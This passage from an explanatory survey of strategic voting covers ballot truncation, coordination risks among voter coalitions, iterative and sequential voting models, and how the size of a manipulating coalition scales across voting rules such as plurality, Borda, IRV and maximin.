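| Alaska, US House, August 2022 | 3 | 188,600 | 56,008 (30%) |
| Oakland school board, District 4, 2022 | 3 | 26,432 | 7,913 (30%) |
| Queens borough president, Democratic primary, 2021 | 3 | 195,096 | 80,182 (41%) |
| Alaska state house, District 6, 2022 | 3 | 9,519 | 5,740 (60%) |
| San Leandro council, District 3, 2018 | 2 | 23,260 | 9,268 (40%) |

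Fox and Bruyns chose these elections to illustrate particular problems, so the elections aren't a representative sample. They are still useful for judging whether short ballots are a sign of strategy.

The clearest case is San Leandro, where only two candidates ran under IRV. A second choice there could not affect the result, yet 40% of voters left it blank, about the same share as in Queens. In the three-candidate races, ranking only one candidate could not help that candidate either. Some voters may have believed it could, but the ballots can't show whether they did.

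Voters may also see little difference between the candidates they leave off. In Alaska's District 6, Vance was the only Republican, running against two independents. About 79% of Vance's supporters listed nobody else, compared with 41% of Flora's. Other voters may not know enough about the remaining candidates to rank them.

Mistakes and data cleaning also shorten ballots. Fox and Bruyns removed write-in candidates and repeated names. They also discarded any rank that a voter gave to two candidates, along with everything below it. Some of their one-name ballots therefore came from people who had filled in more than one rank.

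Organisers also limit how many candidates a voter can list. Minneapolis allows at most three in its council elections. *Partially Informed Elections* (2023) gives the limit as three in Alameda County, California, and five in New York City's Democratic mayoral primaries. If ten candidates are running and the limit is three, a voter has to leave off at least seven.

Limits on how many candidates voters can rank can affect the result even when nobody votes strategically. McCune and colleagues give an example with 480 voters, in which A has 180 first-choice votes, B has 170 and C has 130. Under IRV, C is eliminated, 50 of C's ballots transfer to A and 70 to B, and B wins by 240 to 230. If voters could rank only one candidate, A would win.

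*Ballot Length in Instant Runoff Voting* (2022) proves that with *k* candidates, as many as *k* − 1 of them can each win at a different ballot length. For *k* greater than 3, this takes at least 2*k*² − 2*k* voters if no relevant ties occur, so four candidates need at least 24 voters to produce three different winners. The paper also reports that cutting the rankings short could have changed the outcome in a quarter of the 168 real elections it tested.

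### Elections with several winners

When voters fill several seats, the scoring of unlisted candidates again determines which strategy works. Lieberman and Jones (2026), in *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections*, compare two ways of scoring short ballots, both from a 2012 paper by Baumeister and colleagues. Pessimistic scoring gives unlisted candidates no points, while optimistic scoring gives each of them the points for the next free place on the ballot.

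Pessimistic scoring encourages voters to truncate their ballots. In one of Lieberman and Jones's examples, five voters choose among five candidates, and the two with the highest Borda totals win. A first place earns 4 points and a last place earns none. When the first voter honestly lists *a* > *b* > *c*, the leading totals are 13 for *b*, 12 for *c* and 11 for *a*. If this voter leaves *c* off, *c* drops to 10 points and *a* takes the second seat.

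Optimistic scoring encourages burying instead. In an example with four voters, the first honestly lists *a* > *b* and has no further preferences. The three unlisted candidates get 2 points each from this ballot, and *b* and *e* win with 12 and 11 points to *a*'s 10. If the voter extends the ballot to *a* > *b* > *c* > *d* > *e* just to help *a*, then *e* gets no points from it and falls to 9, so *a* takes *e*'s seat.

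In the 100-voter example, optimistic scoring would make B-only ballots useless. On the scale of 2, 1 and 0, a B-only ballot would give A one point, the same as a B > A > C ballot, and would give C one point instead of none.

Lieberman and Jones found the same contrast under the Chamberlin–Courant rule, which scores each possible set of winners by how highly each voter ranks their favourite member. The Monroe rule, which also requires each winner to represent the same number of voters, fails both later-no-harm and later-no-help under either kind of scoring.

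The single transferable vote (STV), the version of IRV for several seats, does better. Candidates who reach a set quota of votes win seats, and their surplus votes pass to the next candidates ranked on the ballots. Lieberman and Jones prove that, as under IRV, nothing a voter ranks below a candidate can affect whether that candidate wins.

STV can still produce the truncation paradox. Brams gives an example with four candidates and two seats, and Lieberman and Jones acknowledge that some truncation strategies remain. As in Nurmi's example, voters may gain by leaving candidates off their ballots even when this doesn't help any candidate they ranked.

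Which property matters more depends on who is voting. Lieberman and Jones argue that later-no-help is more important when voters don't know all the candidates, since many will honestly rank only a few and, without it, could gain by adding more names. For a panel of critics who have studied every nominee for an award, they prioritise later-no-harm, so that ranking the whole list can't hurt a critic's favourite.

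## Coordinating the group, and what happens when others reply

The calculations so far assume that the right number of voters change their ballots and that no one else does. In practice, a group may be unable to agree on who should switch. When the tally is public, the voters who stand to lose can also see the result changing and revise their ballots in reply.

### Too many or too few

Slinko and White study a simple version of the first problem. The would-be manipulators have the same real preferences and are considering the same insincere ballot, while everyone else votes sincerely. The only uncertainty is how many of the manipulators will cast the insincere ballot. A strategic vote is safe if it can't leave them worse off than sincere voting, however many of them cast it. They risk overshooting if the vote can backfire because too many of them cast it, and undershooting if it can backfire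 because too few do.

Four voters using the Borda count are enough to show overshooting. Two of them rank a > b > c, one ranks b > c > a and one ranks c > b > a, and alphabetical order breaks ties. The first two can each bury b by voting a > c > b:

| Number who bury b | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 3 | b |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | a, on the tie-break |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | c |

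Either voter can elect their favourite alone. If both try, they elect c, whom both like least.

In a larger example from Slinko and White, 94 voters give B 99 Borda points, A 96 and C 87. Seventeen of them rank A > B > C and might bury B by ranking B last. If four to eight do so, A wins, but if ten or more do, C wins. Suppose the 17 can't communicate and each independently has a 35% chance of burying B. Then four to eight of them bury B about 80% of the time, and ten or more do about 4% of the time. If they all reason alike and all bury B, C wins. With a running tally, they don't have to guess as long as they move one at a time, because they can stop as soon as A is ahead.

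Undershooting is rarer, and Slinko and White need more than three candidates to produce it. In their example, 41 voters use the Borda count to choose among five candidates, and C wins with 110 points to 109 for E and 102 for B. Some voters rank A > B > C > D > E and consider voting B > A > D > C > E, which adds a point to B and takes one from C. If eight of them do this, B, their second choice, wins. If only two to six do, C falls behind E but B doesn't catch up, so E, their last choice, wins.

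Under plurality, voters with the same preferences who desert a losing favourite for one other candidate run neither risk, because either that candidate wins or the leader stays in front. For this reason, Slinko and White count voting for Gore as safe for the Nader supporters. The 13 voters who desert C for B in the 100-voter example are also safe, since B wins if at least nine of them switch and otherwise the winner stays the same. Under the Borda count, B's 32 supporters can also safely bury A, because C reaches only 88 points even if they all do it.

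Slinko and White use this idea to strengthen the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. They prove that under any non-dictatorial rule that lets each of three or more candidates win, a single voter can sometimes get a better winner with a safe vote. Fear of miscoordination therefore can't prevent manipulation in every election under such a rule, though it may help in particular ones. In one of their examples, 33 voters use the veto rule and every available manipulation is unsafe.

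Voters with different preferences may also disagree about who should switch, even under plurality. Suppose one voter ranks a > b > c, another ranks b > a > c, and two others vote for c, who wins. If the first voter switches to b, then b ties with c and wins alphabetically. If the second switches to a instead, a wins the same tie-break. If both switch, they only exchange votes and c still wins. Each would prefer the other to switch, so they have to negotiate as well as coordinate. Ottinger's and Goodell's supporters in New York had the same difficulty. The 45 voters who prefer B to A in the 100-voter example don't have this problem, because B is the only candidate who can replace A as the winner.

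### When the other side replies

A safe vote is safe only while everyone outside the group votes sincerely. Slinko and White give the danger of provoking an unfavourable response as one reason people might not vote strategically at all.

Under plurality, the 13 deserters raise B to 45 votes, leaving A with 40 and C with 15. The 15 voters still with C rank C > A > B, so B's lead gives them a reason to switch to A. If five of them switch, A and B tie at 45 and A wins the alphabetical tie-break. If a sixth switches, A wins by 46 to 45. B's supporters can't gain more votes in response, because everyone who prefers B to A already votes for B. If all 15 switch, A wins by 55 to 45, the same as in the last round under IRV.

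The 15 could also act first. If five of them move to A while B still has 32 votes, A has 45 and B can at best tie. They give up very little, since only 28 voters prefer C to A and C can't win without more.

With ranked ballots, the 40 voters who rank A > B > C can join in too. Under the Borda count, they can bury B just as B's supporters can bury A. The table shows what happens if each group either votes sincerely or buries its rival as a block, and C's supporters stay sincere:

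| | A's 40 supporters are sincere | A's 40 supporters bury B |
|---|---|---|
| **B's 32 supporters are sincere** | A 127, B 117, C 56: A wins | A 127, B 77, C 96: A wins |
| **B's 32 supporters bury A** | A 95, B 117, C 88: B wins | A 95, B 77, C 128: C wins |

If both groups bury, C wins with 128 points, although 72 of the 100 voters rank C last.

The two sides could elect C without either wanting to. Suppose they take turns, each burying the other's candidate on just enough ballots to regain the lead. B's side starts with 11 ballots, one of A's supporters responds, a twelfth supporter of B follows, and so on. After 27 of B's supporters and 17 of A's have moved, all three candidates have exactly 100 points and A wins alphabetically. One more ballot burying A would give A 99 points, B 100 and C 101, so B's supporters need an accurate tally to know that they should stop at the tie.

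Moving first can be an advantage in this contest. If all 32 of B's supporters have already buried A, A's supporters can't make A win by burying B, because that would take 22 of them and C wins once 15 do it. They do better to accept B, unless the 15 voters who rank C > A > B help by putting A first. Then only seven of A's supporters need to bury B to produce a 110–110 tie, which A wins. But moving first works only if ballots are final, because when voters can edit them, neither side can be sure the other won't back down.

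Under maximin, burying B doesn't help A's supporters either. After 28 of B's supporters have buried A, any such reply large enough to change the winner elects C. The voters who rank C > A > B can restore A with far fewer people. Each one who moves A above C raises A's support over C by one. One is enough if 28 voters bury A, and five are enough if all 32 do, because A and B then tie at 45.

### One voter at a time

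In iterative voting, people vote, see the count and revise their ballots repeatedly. The standard model starts with everyone casting a sincere ballot. One voter at a time then makes whatever change gives the best immediate result, assuming nobody else will change their ballot. The process stops when no single voter can gain by changing, a state known as a Nash equilibrium. *Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting* (2016) connects this process to the question, studied by economists since Cournot in 1838, of whether a series of individual improvements ever ends.

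Reshef Meir and colleagues proved in 2010 that, under plurality, voters who keep changing their votes in response to one another always stop eventually if a fixed order breaks ties. Reijngoud and Endriss give the maximum number of changes as the number of candidates times the number of strategic voters, so three candidates and 100 strategic voters would allow at most 300 changes. Surugue and Destercke extend several results of this kind to voters who are unsure of the totals.

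However, Kavner and Xia (2021) report in *Strategic Behavior is Bliss* that this guarantee can fail if several voters move at once, if they accept any improvement instead of looking for the best one, or if some votes count for more than others. Among rules that give fixed points for each place, only plurality and the veto rule are certain to settle. The Borda count, maximin and IRV may not settle. Reijngoud and Endriss show that the Copeland rule, which scores candidates by their head-to-head wins minus their losses, can fail to settle with just two voters. When one ranks a > b > c and the other c > b > a, the winner goes from a to b, back to a, then to c, and back to a.

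This kind of response can't change the winner in the 100-voter example. Kavner and Xia explain that under plurality, only candidates who start within one vote of winning can ever win. A leads B by eight, so no voter can gain by switching alone, and no one switches. The winner can change only if some voters switch before they can see any effect, because they expect others to follow.

When two candidates are close enough, the one who beats the other head to head wins. Supporters of the remaining candidates take turns switching to one or the other, and the candidate who can draw more of these voters finishes ahead.

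In a three-way tie, the winner can depend on who moves first. Kavner and Xia give an example with nine voters, relabelled here:

| Number of voters | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| 3 | a > c > b |
| 2 | b > c > a |
| 1 | b > a > c |
| 3 | c > b > a |

Each candidate has three votes, and a wins the alphabetical tie-break. If one of the three voters in the last row moves first, that voter switches to b, b wins, and no voter can get a better result by switching again. If one of the two voters in the second row moves first, that voter switches to c. The single voter in the third row responds by switching to a, the other voter in the second row then switches to c, and c is the final winner.

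### Everyone at once

Members watching the same web page may not wait for one another before changing their votes. *Trembling toward Duverger* (Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) studies what happens when everyone sees the same plurality totals and revises at the same moment.

A lone voter can rarely change the result, so the model assumes that each voter imagines every other ballot has a tiny, independent chance of going to a different candidate. She then chooses the ballot that does best in the likeliest cases where her vote would matter. If A has 40 votes, B has 32 and C has 28, about four ballots would have to move from A to B to tie those two, but about six would have to move from A to C to give C a chance. When each move is very unlikely, four are far more likely than six, so a C supporter considers only the race between A and B.

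Weigel and colleagues prove that if the runner-up leads every lower candidate by at least four votes, then after one round of revision everyone votes for whichever of the top two they prefer, and nobody wants to switch again. With three candidates, a lead of two is enough. In the 100-voter example, B leads C by four, so C's 28 supporters all switch, 15 to A and 13 to B, and A wins by 55 to 45. The 13 who switch to B never put B ahead, because the other 15 switch to A at the same time.

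The result is less predictable when second and third place are close. Weigel and colleagues give an example with nine voters in which the count for A, B and C goes from 4–3–2 to 7–2–0 and then to 4–5–0. In the first round, C's two supporters move to B, while B's three supporters, who like A almost as much, move to A. Once C has no votes, B's original supporters return and B wins.

In some elections, the totals never settle and instead repeat in a cycle. In one example with six voters, they go from 2–2–2 to 1–1–4, then to 0–0–6 and back to 2–2–2. In another six-voter example, B leads alone in one round and A leads alone in the next two, before a three-way tie starts the cycle again, so the winner depends on when voting closes. Larger electorates can have longer cycles, even with only three candidates. With 27 voters, the totals can repeat every five rounds and the individual ballots every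 ten.

Cycles like these require a near-tie below the leader, and near-ties become rarer as the electorate grows. If voters' preferences are drawn independently from any fixed distribution, the chance that one round fails to settle the vote shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of voters. Weigel and colleagues conclude that voters coordinate mostly in response to a clear first poll, while repeated polls in a close three-way race may keep them switching. They leave open whether this happens in real elections.

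### Private hints and shared counts

Myatt argues that when voters learn about the race privately, a weak candidate's remaining supporters can have less reason to leave as others desert. This is surprising, because desertion would seem to give them more reason to leave.

A Goodell supporter in New York in 1970 who mainly wants to stop Buckley can affect the result only if Goodell or Ottinger is about to tie him. Either of them needs 63.5% of the liberal vote to do that. She has some private hint about which liberal is stronger, perhaps from talking to friends.

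If other liberals vote sincerely, Ottinger can tie for first only if 63.5% of liberals prefer him, and the same is true of Goodell. These two situations are so different that a liberal voter can judge from even a vague hint which is more likely. She therefore has a strong reason to support whichever candidate the hint favours.

If other liberals are also acting on hints, a much smaller real lead is enough, because their desertion magnifies it. She now has to tell a small lead for Ottinger from a small lead for Goodell, and her hint is a poor guide to that. Her reason to desert is therefore weaker when others are deserting, because, as Myatt puts it, she worries that the bandwagon may be rolling the other way.

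The model predicts that some voters, but not all, will desert their preferred candidate, and that a few will be misled by their hints into switching to the weaker challenger. This fits the New York result better than earlier theories, which predicted that one liberal candidate would lose all support or that the two would tie. Myatt calculates that if each voter's information was as good as asking 25 random people, only 52.8% of liberals really preferred Ottinger, though he received 60.2% of their votes.

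Myatt also applied the model to the 270 English constituencies where the Conservatives won between a third and a half of the three-party vote in 1997. Working backwards from the results, he estimated each challenger's real support and what would have happened if everyone had voted sincerely. The answer depends on how well informed voters were:

| Each voter's information is as good as asking | Seats the Conservatives lost to strategic voting | Share of trailing challengers' supporters who deserted |
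|---|---|---|
| 20 people | 77 | 35.8% |
| 10 people | 62 | 31.9% |
| 5 people | 47 | 26.3% |
| 2 people | 18 | 14.6% |

The shares in the last column are for voters who correctly judged which challenger is ahead. Myatt concentrates on the third row, in which Labour gains 36 of the seats and the Liberal Democrats gain 11. The 26.3% in that row is close to the 24.4% that Stephen Fisher estimated from survey data. Independent evidence also indicates that voters were badly informed. Of those who expected their favourite party to come second, 68.5% saw it come third.

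Myatt calls the exercise only indicative. It assumes that all Labour and Liberal Democrat supporters ranked the Conservatives last, although many Liberal Democrats ranked Labour last. The estimates also vary widely depending on a quantity that nobody has measured directly.

With a public running tally, everyone sees the same figures and knows that everyone else does. Myatt shows that if a public signal is precise enough, the bandwagon effect returns. Each desertion strengthens the case for the next, and voters coordinate fully behind one challenger. His caution about private hints therefore applies much more to a constituency where people rely on conversation and scattered polls than to a club vote with a live count, for which the model of Weigel and colleagues is the better guide.

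### Voting early or late

If replies can undo a flip, it matters who moves last. Under plurality, the 13 C voters who might switch to B do best to stay with C until just before voting closes. If at least nine of them switch in the final minute, the 15 who rank C > A > B have no time to respond. An organiser can make this late switch harder by keeping the closing time secret. The 15 can protect themselves by moving to A earlier, but they have to anticipate the switch while the tally still shows A eight votes ahead.

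In several models, each vote is final and voters choose when to cast it. *Strategic Sequential Voting* (González-Díaz, Herold and Domínguez, 2016) models a plurality election with two voting periods, with the count published after the first. Voting early makes a candidate look stronger and may attract other voters, while waiting lets a voter see which candidates can still win.

González-Díaz and colleagues' results depend on how much a voter likes her second choice. They give it a value *v* between 0, for her last choice, and 1, for her favourite. If all the candidates have the same prospects at the start and people respond to the early count by favouring stronger candidates, voters with *v* below a threshold vote early for their favourite, and those above it wait. The early voters are called partisans, and those who wait are called averters because they mainly want to keep their last choice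 out.

Under similar assumptions, the voters don't all choose to vote in the same period. A voter can gain by waiting to see the count if everyone else votes early. But if everyone else waits, she learns nothing by also waiting, and may do better to vote first and influence them.

Tsang and Larson (2017) reach a different conclusion with three voters in *If You Like It, then You Shoulda Put a Sticker on It*. The voters have the preferences A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, and each gets 3 points if their first choice wins, 2 for their second and 0 for their third. In each round, a voter can cast a final, public vote or wait. Ties are broken at random.

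Suppose three voters have two rounds in which to vote, and everyone knows everyone's preferences. If the first voter votes for A, their favourite, in the first round while the others wait, the other two can then both vote for C, who is the third voter's favourite and the second voter's second choice. C wins, and the first voter gets nothing. Voting early for a favourite shows the others which candidate they need to beat. In the equilibrium that Tsang and Larson find, nobody does this, and each voter either waits in the first round, with probability 80%, or votes for their second choice as a compromise, with probability 20%.

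If voters don't know one another's preferences, and each voter is equally likely to have any of the three rankings, everyone waits until the last round and then votes sincerely. With two more rounds to come, a voter who goes first and votes for their favourite averages about 2.17 points if the others wait, compared with 2.26 if they wait too. This result holds for any number of rounds. A running tally would stay empty until the end, so the election would work like an ordinary secret ballot.

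Tsang and Larson compare this to work by Sandholm and Vulkan on bargaining with deadlines, in which the parties also wait until the last moment because an early offer reveals weakness. They also cite a two-period voting model by Dekel and Piccione in which waiting is best. González-Díaz and colleagues reach a different result, which they attribute largely to timing, since voters in Dekel and Piccione's model choose which period to vote in before they know which candidate they prefer, so partisans can't decide to vote early.

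Tsang and Larson don't expect real people to wait like this, since people are impatient and enjoy expressing an opinion. Their equilibrium also depends on a small, symmetrical example, but the conflict between influencing others and learning from them carries over to larger votes. That conflict nearly disappears when people can edit their ballots, because they can vote for their favourite early to make that candidate look strong and still switch to another at the end.

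### Whether the replies improve the result

Voters who respond to a tally can make the result better or worse. Researchers have mainly judged results by whether the winner is the Condorcet winner and by the sum of how much each voter likes the winner.

Reijngoud and Endriss used the first test. They simulated elections with five candidates and 10 to 100 voters, and others with 50 voters and three to 15 candidates. For each combination, they generated 10,000 sets of ballots that had a Condorcet winner, with every ranking equally likely. In the first experiment, voters saw the order of finish after each round and took turns moving their favourite among the top two or three candidates to first place on their ballots. Reijngoud and Endriss call these voters pragmatists because they don't try to work out their best ballot.

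In the elections with 50 voters and five candidates, these responses made plurality and IRV significantly more likely to elect the Condorcet winner, and plurality improved more. They had no significant effect under the Borda count. Considering only the top two candidates usually helped more than considering three. Under plurality, however, considering three helped more when there were about a dozen or more candidates, because the Condorcet winner was then less likely to start in the top two.

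In the second experiment, plurality voters looked for their best response to the tally. When they saw the scores, the Condorcet winner won significantly more often. When they saw only the order of finish, there was no significant difference, and only 38% of the elections had settled after 10,000 rounds. Without the scores, voters can't tell whether switching their vote could matter, so some keep switching to no effect while others are too cautious to switch.

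These results support publishing full plurality totals if people are going to respond to a tally anyway. They are much weaker evidence about the Borda count, because the pragmatists in the simulations only promote a front-runner to first place and never bury one, and burying is what elects C in the 100-voter example.

Kavner and Xia used the second test. A candidate earns a fixed number of points for its place in each voter's ranking. They compare the sincere winner's total with that of the worst winner that can result when voters respond one at a time under plurality. In their nine-voter example, first, second and third place earn 2, 1 and 0 points. The sincere winner, a, has 7 points, while the possible final winners, b and c, have 9 and 11.

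It can also go badly wrong. Kavner and Xia construct elections in which the loss grows in proportion to the number of voters. With 98 voters, their recipe gives these preferences:

| Number of voters | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| 33 | a > c > b |
| 33 | b > a > c |
| 15 | c > a > b |
| 17 | c > b > a |

Under plurality, a and b tie at 33 votes and a wins the alphabetical tie-break. Supporters of c then abandon it one by one, and b wins because 17 of them prefer b and only 15 prefer a. On the same points measure, the winner's total falls from 114 for a to 83 for b. The loss is large because 81 voters rank a first or second, while 48 rank b last. The first test doesn't apply because there is no Condorcet winner: b beats a by 50 to 48, a beats c by 66 to 32, and c beats b by 65 to 33.

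Kavner and Xia prove that such losses are the exception if every ranking is equally likely, and that responding to the tally then raises the total on average, whatever order people move in. The average gain doesn't grow in proportion to the electorate, so in a large electorate it is very small per voter. Responses in this model change the winner only when the sincere result is a near-tie, which is unusual.

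The gain also depends on the assumption about preferences. Kavner and Xia (2024), in *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting*, consider electorates in which a and b are equally popular, c is less popular, and only four of the six rankings occur. Most people rank either a > b > c or b > c > a, with equal probability, and c's supporters are equally likely to rank a or b second. On average, responding still raises the total when the number of voters is odd. When the number is even, responding raises the total if c has more than a fifth of the support and lowers it if c has less. Kavner and Xia also report that simulations and experiments with human subjects have been inconclusive about the effect on voters' welfare.

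The voting rule matters more than these averages suggest. Simina Brânzei and colleagues found that when utilities match the points on the ballot, responses under plurality can lower total utility by at most one point, whereas under the Borda count the largest possible loss grows steadily as voters are added. The 100-voter example fits this pattern. A is the Condorcet winner and has the highest Borda total, so electing B would be worse by either test. Under plurality, B wins only if the 13 voters who prefer B respond and too few of the 15 who prefer A do. Under the Borda count, a full response from both leading groups produces the worst result of all.

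## How large the minority must be, and how often it can succeed

In the 100-voter example, nine deserters can change the winner under plurality. How typical this is depends on whether one counts the elections that a group of fixed size, say 100 voters, could change, or those that some group, however large, could change. The first kind may be rare even if most elections are of the second kind. How common each kind is depends mainly on how evenly the voters are divided.

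### The square-root law

Condorcet wrote in 1785 that each voter has very little influence when a great many people vote. Xia (2023), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, works out how little. Suppose that voters form their preferences independently and that every ranking is equally likely, an assumption that theorists call impartial culture. If there are *n* voters, the chance that some group of at most *k* of them could get a winner they all prefer is then of order

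*k* / √*n*

until *k* reaches about √*n*. "Of order" means that the formula leaves out a constant factor, which depends on the voting rule and the number of candidates. Xia proves this for many rules, including the Borda count, maximin and IRV.

The square root comes from the size of the gaps between candidates' totals when people vote at random. Under plurality with three candidates, each voter is then equally likely to raise A's lead over B by one, lower it by one or leave it unchanged. The average change is 0 and the variance is ⅔, so after *n* votes the lead has a standard deviation of √(2*n*/3). With 10,000 voters, each candidate gets about 3,333 votes, but the standard deviation of the lead is only 82. With a million voters, it is 816. Pritchard and Wilson (2009), in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, show that under every scoring rule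 the totals grow in proportion to *n*, while the differences between them grow only in proportion to √*n*.

A group of *k* deserters can overcome any gap smaller than *k*. Since the likely gaps are spread over a range of roughly √*n* votes, and the small ones are about equally likely, each extra member adds about 1/√*n* to the group's chance. For plurality with three candidates, a normal approximation gives these figures:

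| Size of the group | Chance with 10,000 voters | Chance with 1,000,000 voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| 10 | 14% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 89% | 14% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 89% |

An 89% chance takes 1% of the smaller electorate but only 0.1% of the larger one.

These are the chances that a suitable group exists in the electorate. Ten particular people who all rank C > B > A would succeed about a sixth as often, because A would also have to finish first and B second.

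Electing the candidate in last place is much harder, because all the candidates must be nearly level. For most scoring rules, Xia finds the chance is of order (*k*/√*n*) to the power *m* − 1, where *m* is the number of candidates. Ignoring constant factors, if *k* is a tenth of √*n* and there are three candidates, that is about 1% instead of 10%.

### The smallest group that can succeed

Pritchard and Wilson also calculate how many voters a successful group needs in a large, evenly divided electorate. They show that only groups supporting the runner-up need to be considered, and that the most useful recruits rank the runner-up immediately above the leader. The new ballots must let the runner-up catch the leader and reach the average score of all the candidates. If the runner-up does both, the group can divide the lower places on its ballots so that no third candidate overtakes.

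As before, each recruit closes the gap by one vote under plurality and by *m* − 2 points under the Borda count. With 10,000 voters, the average size of the smallest successful group works out as follows:

| Candidates | Plurality | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49 | 85 |
| 4 | 37 | 47 |
| 5 | 30 | 35 |

With three candidates, the Borda count takes nearly twice as many manipulators as plurality, but with five candidates the difference almost disappears. Pritchard and Wilson also warn that comparisons between scoring rules change considerably with five or more candidates.

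### When preferences lean one way

The square-root law depends on the candidates being equally popular. Suppose instead that each voter independently chooses A, B or C with probabilities of 40%, 32% and 28%, the shares in the 100-voter example.

| Voters | A's average lead over B | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 800 | 84 |
| 1,000,000 | 80,000 | 845 |

With 100 voters, chance alone often brings B within a few votes of A. With 10,000, a group of 100 could succeed only if A's lead were about 700 votes below its average, which is more than eight standard deviations. In practice, the group needs about 800 members, or 8% of the electorate, and with a million voters it would still need about 8%. Xia proves more generally that if voters' leanings rule out a near-tie, a group's chance of success is exponentially small until its size reaches some fixed share of the electorate.

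Voters who influence one another can have the same effect, even if the candidates are equally popular on average, because shared movements don't cancel out the way independent choices largely do in a large electorate. Suppose that A and B are expected to tie among a million voters, but late news could move many people in the same direction. If the standard deviation of the lead is 5% of the electorate, or 50,000 votes, a group of 1,000 can close the gap only about 1.6% of the time. For an even chance, it needs about 34,000 members, or 3.4% of the electorate, and that percentage is the same however many people vote.

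Correlation doesn't always protect the leader. Xia also considers a worst case in which an adversary can alter a fixed share of the ballots, however small, after people have voted. The adversary can then create near-ties, so a small group's chance of changing the winner no longer shrinks as the electorate grows.

### Groups of any size in an evenly divided electorate

Kim and Roush proved in 1996 that if the group can be any size, the chance that some group could change the result approaches 100% in large, evenly divided electorates (the "impartial culture" model). This holds for plurality, the Borda count and maximin. Under plurality with *m* candidates, the leader has only about 1/*m* of the votes, while about half the voters prefer any given challenger to the leader and could elect that challenger by voting together.

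IRV is an exception. De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026), in *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV*, prove that in large electorates of this kind, IRV is almost always manipulable unless there is a super Condorcet winner. They calculate how often a group could change the IRV winner:

| Candidates | Manipulable elections |
|---|---|
| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 5 | 50% |
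| 7 | 72% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 14 | 96% |

With three candidates, the chance of success under the square-root law for IRV levels off at 17%, however large the group. Xia's formula doesn't show this limit because it leaves out constant factors. Durand notes that, for the same reason, the formula can't be used to compare voting rules.

The two-round runoff, in which the top two candidates on first places go to a second round, is the same as IRV when there are three candidates. With four or more, de Panafieu and colleagues prove that its rate approaches 100%. Their proof has the group split its votes between the challenger and a weaker candidate, so that the leader misses the second round. Suppose that 100 voters are evenly divided among A, B, C and D, that A wins, and that the 50 who prefer B to A want to elect B:

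1. The other 50 vote sincerely, which gives A 25 votes, C 12½, D 12½ and B none. (The halves are averages.)
2. Of the group, 35 vote for B and 15 for C, so B has 35, C has 27½ and A has 25. A is out.
3. In the second round, B gets the group's 35 votes and those of a third of the other 50, for a total of nearly 52, and beats C.

With three candidates, the group is just too small to do this. A would have 33⅓ votes. To draw level, C would need 16⅔ votes from the group and B would need 33⅓, which together use up all 50.

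Impartial culture is unrealistic, but de Panafieu and colleagues note that researchers widely regard it as a worst case. Real electorates usually have a stronger candidate.

### How far ahead the leader must be

In 1967, Oliver Williamson and Thomas Sargent proposed a model that adds such a candidate in the simplest way. In this model, called perturbed culture, each voter has the same shared ranking with probability θ and a random ranking otherwise. Durand uses it to find how large θ must be before a rule becomes safe.

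Let A be the candidate at the top of the common ranking. Under plurality, A's share of the votes is θ + (1 − θ)/*m*, because everyone with the common ranking votes for A and so does one in *m* of the rest. The voters who prefer B to A are half of those with random rankings, or (1 − θ)/2. By the flip condition, B can win if this group is larger than A's vote:

(1 − θ)/2 > θ + (1 − θ)/*m*.

Multiplying by 2*m* and collecting the terms in θ gives

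θ < (*m* − 2)/(3*m* − 2).

The threshold is 1/7 with three candidates and 1/5 with four, and it approaches 1/3 as the number of candidates grows. At exactly 1/7, A has 3/7 of the votes, and 3/7 of voters prefer B to A.

If θ is 10%, A has 40% of first places and 45% of voters prefer B to A, as in the 100-voter example. With 100 voters drawn at random from this model, the group that prefers B outnumbers A's supporters by an average of 5, but the standard deviation is 9, so B often can't win. With 10,000 voters, the average margin is 500 and the standard deviation is only 92, so B almost always can. In large electorates, the manipulation rate therefore drops from nearly 100% just below the threshold to nearly 0% just above it. Durand proves that on either side of the threshold, the rate approaches its limit exponentially fast as voters are added.

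The runoff threshold comes from the trick in the four-candidate example, where the group has to lift both B and a weaker candidate above A. B starts with no votes from outside the group, while the weaker candidate already has (1 − θ)/(2*m*). Lifting both takes more than half of the voters with random rankings once θ exceeds (*m* − 3)/(5*m* − 3), which is 0 with three candidates and 1/17 with four.

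For IRV the threshold is 0. In any set of *k* remaining candidates, A has θ + (1 − θ)/*k* of the votes, which is above the average of 1/*k* whenever θ is positive. A is therefore a super Condorcet winner, and no group can succeed.

### Families of voting rules

In July 2026, Durand extended this analysis to nearly all the standard rules that use rankings. Many of them turned out to share a threshold:

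| Rules | Threshold | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Maximin family | 1/7 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Two-round runoff | (*m* − 3)/(5*m* − 3) | 0% | 9% | 15% |
| Baldwin family | (*m* − 2)/(4*m* − 5) | 14% | 20% | 23% |
| Black family | 1/4 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Plurality | (*m* − 2)/(3*m* − 2) | 14% | 23% | 29% |
| Borda count | (*m* − 2)/(*m* + 1) | 25% | 50% | 73% |

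A lower threshold is better because the rule is then safe with less agreement among voters. According to the table, at θ = 10% with three candidates, plurality, maximin and the Borda count are manipulable and IRV is safe, as in the 100-voter example.

The three families all elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. They differ in how strong that candidate must be to withstand a group that buries them:

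- The maximin family includes ranked pairs, Schulze and Young, rules that differ from maximin mainly in how they resolve cycles. A pair-safe Condorcet winner is safe under all of them. In the model, θ + (1 − θ)/3 of voters prefer A to both B and any third candidate, and this exceeds the (1 − θ)/2 who prefer B to A when θ is above 1/7. Only three candidates enter into the comparison, so adding more doesn't change the threshold.
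- The Baldwin rule repeatedly removes the candidate with the lowest Borda score. Kemeny and Dodgson, which look for the smallest changes that would make the ballots consistent or produce a Condorcet winner, have the same threshold. Here a group can add together the damage it does to A in several comparisons, so extra candidates make the rules more vulnerable.
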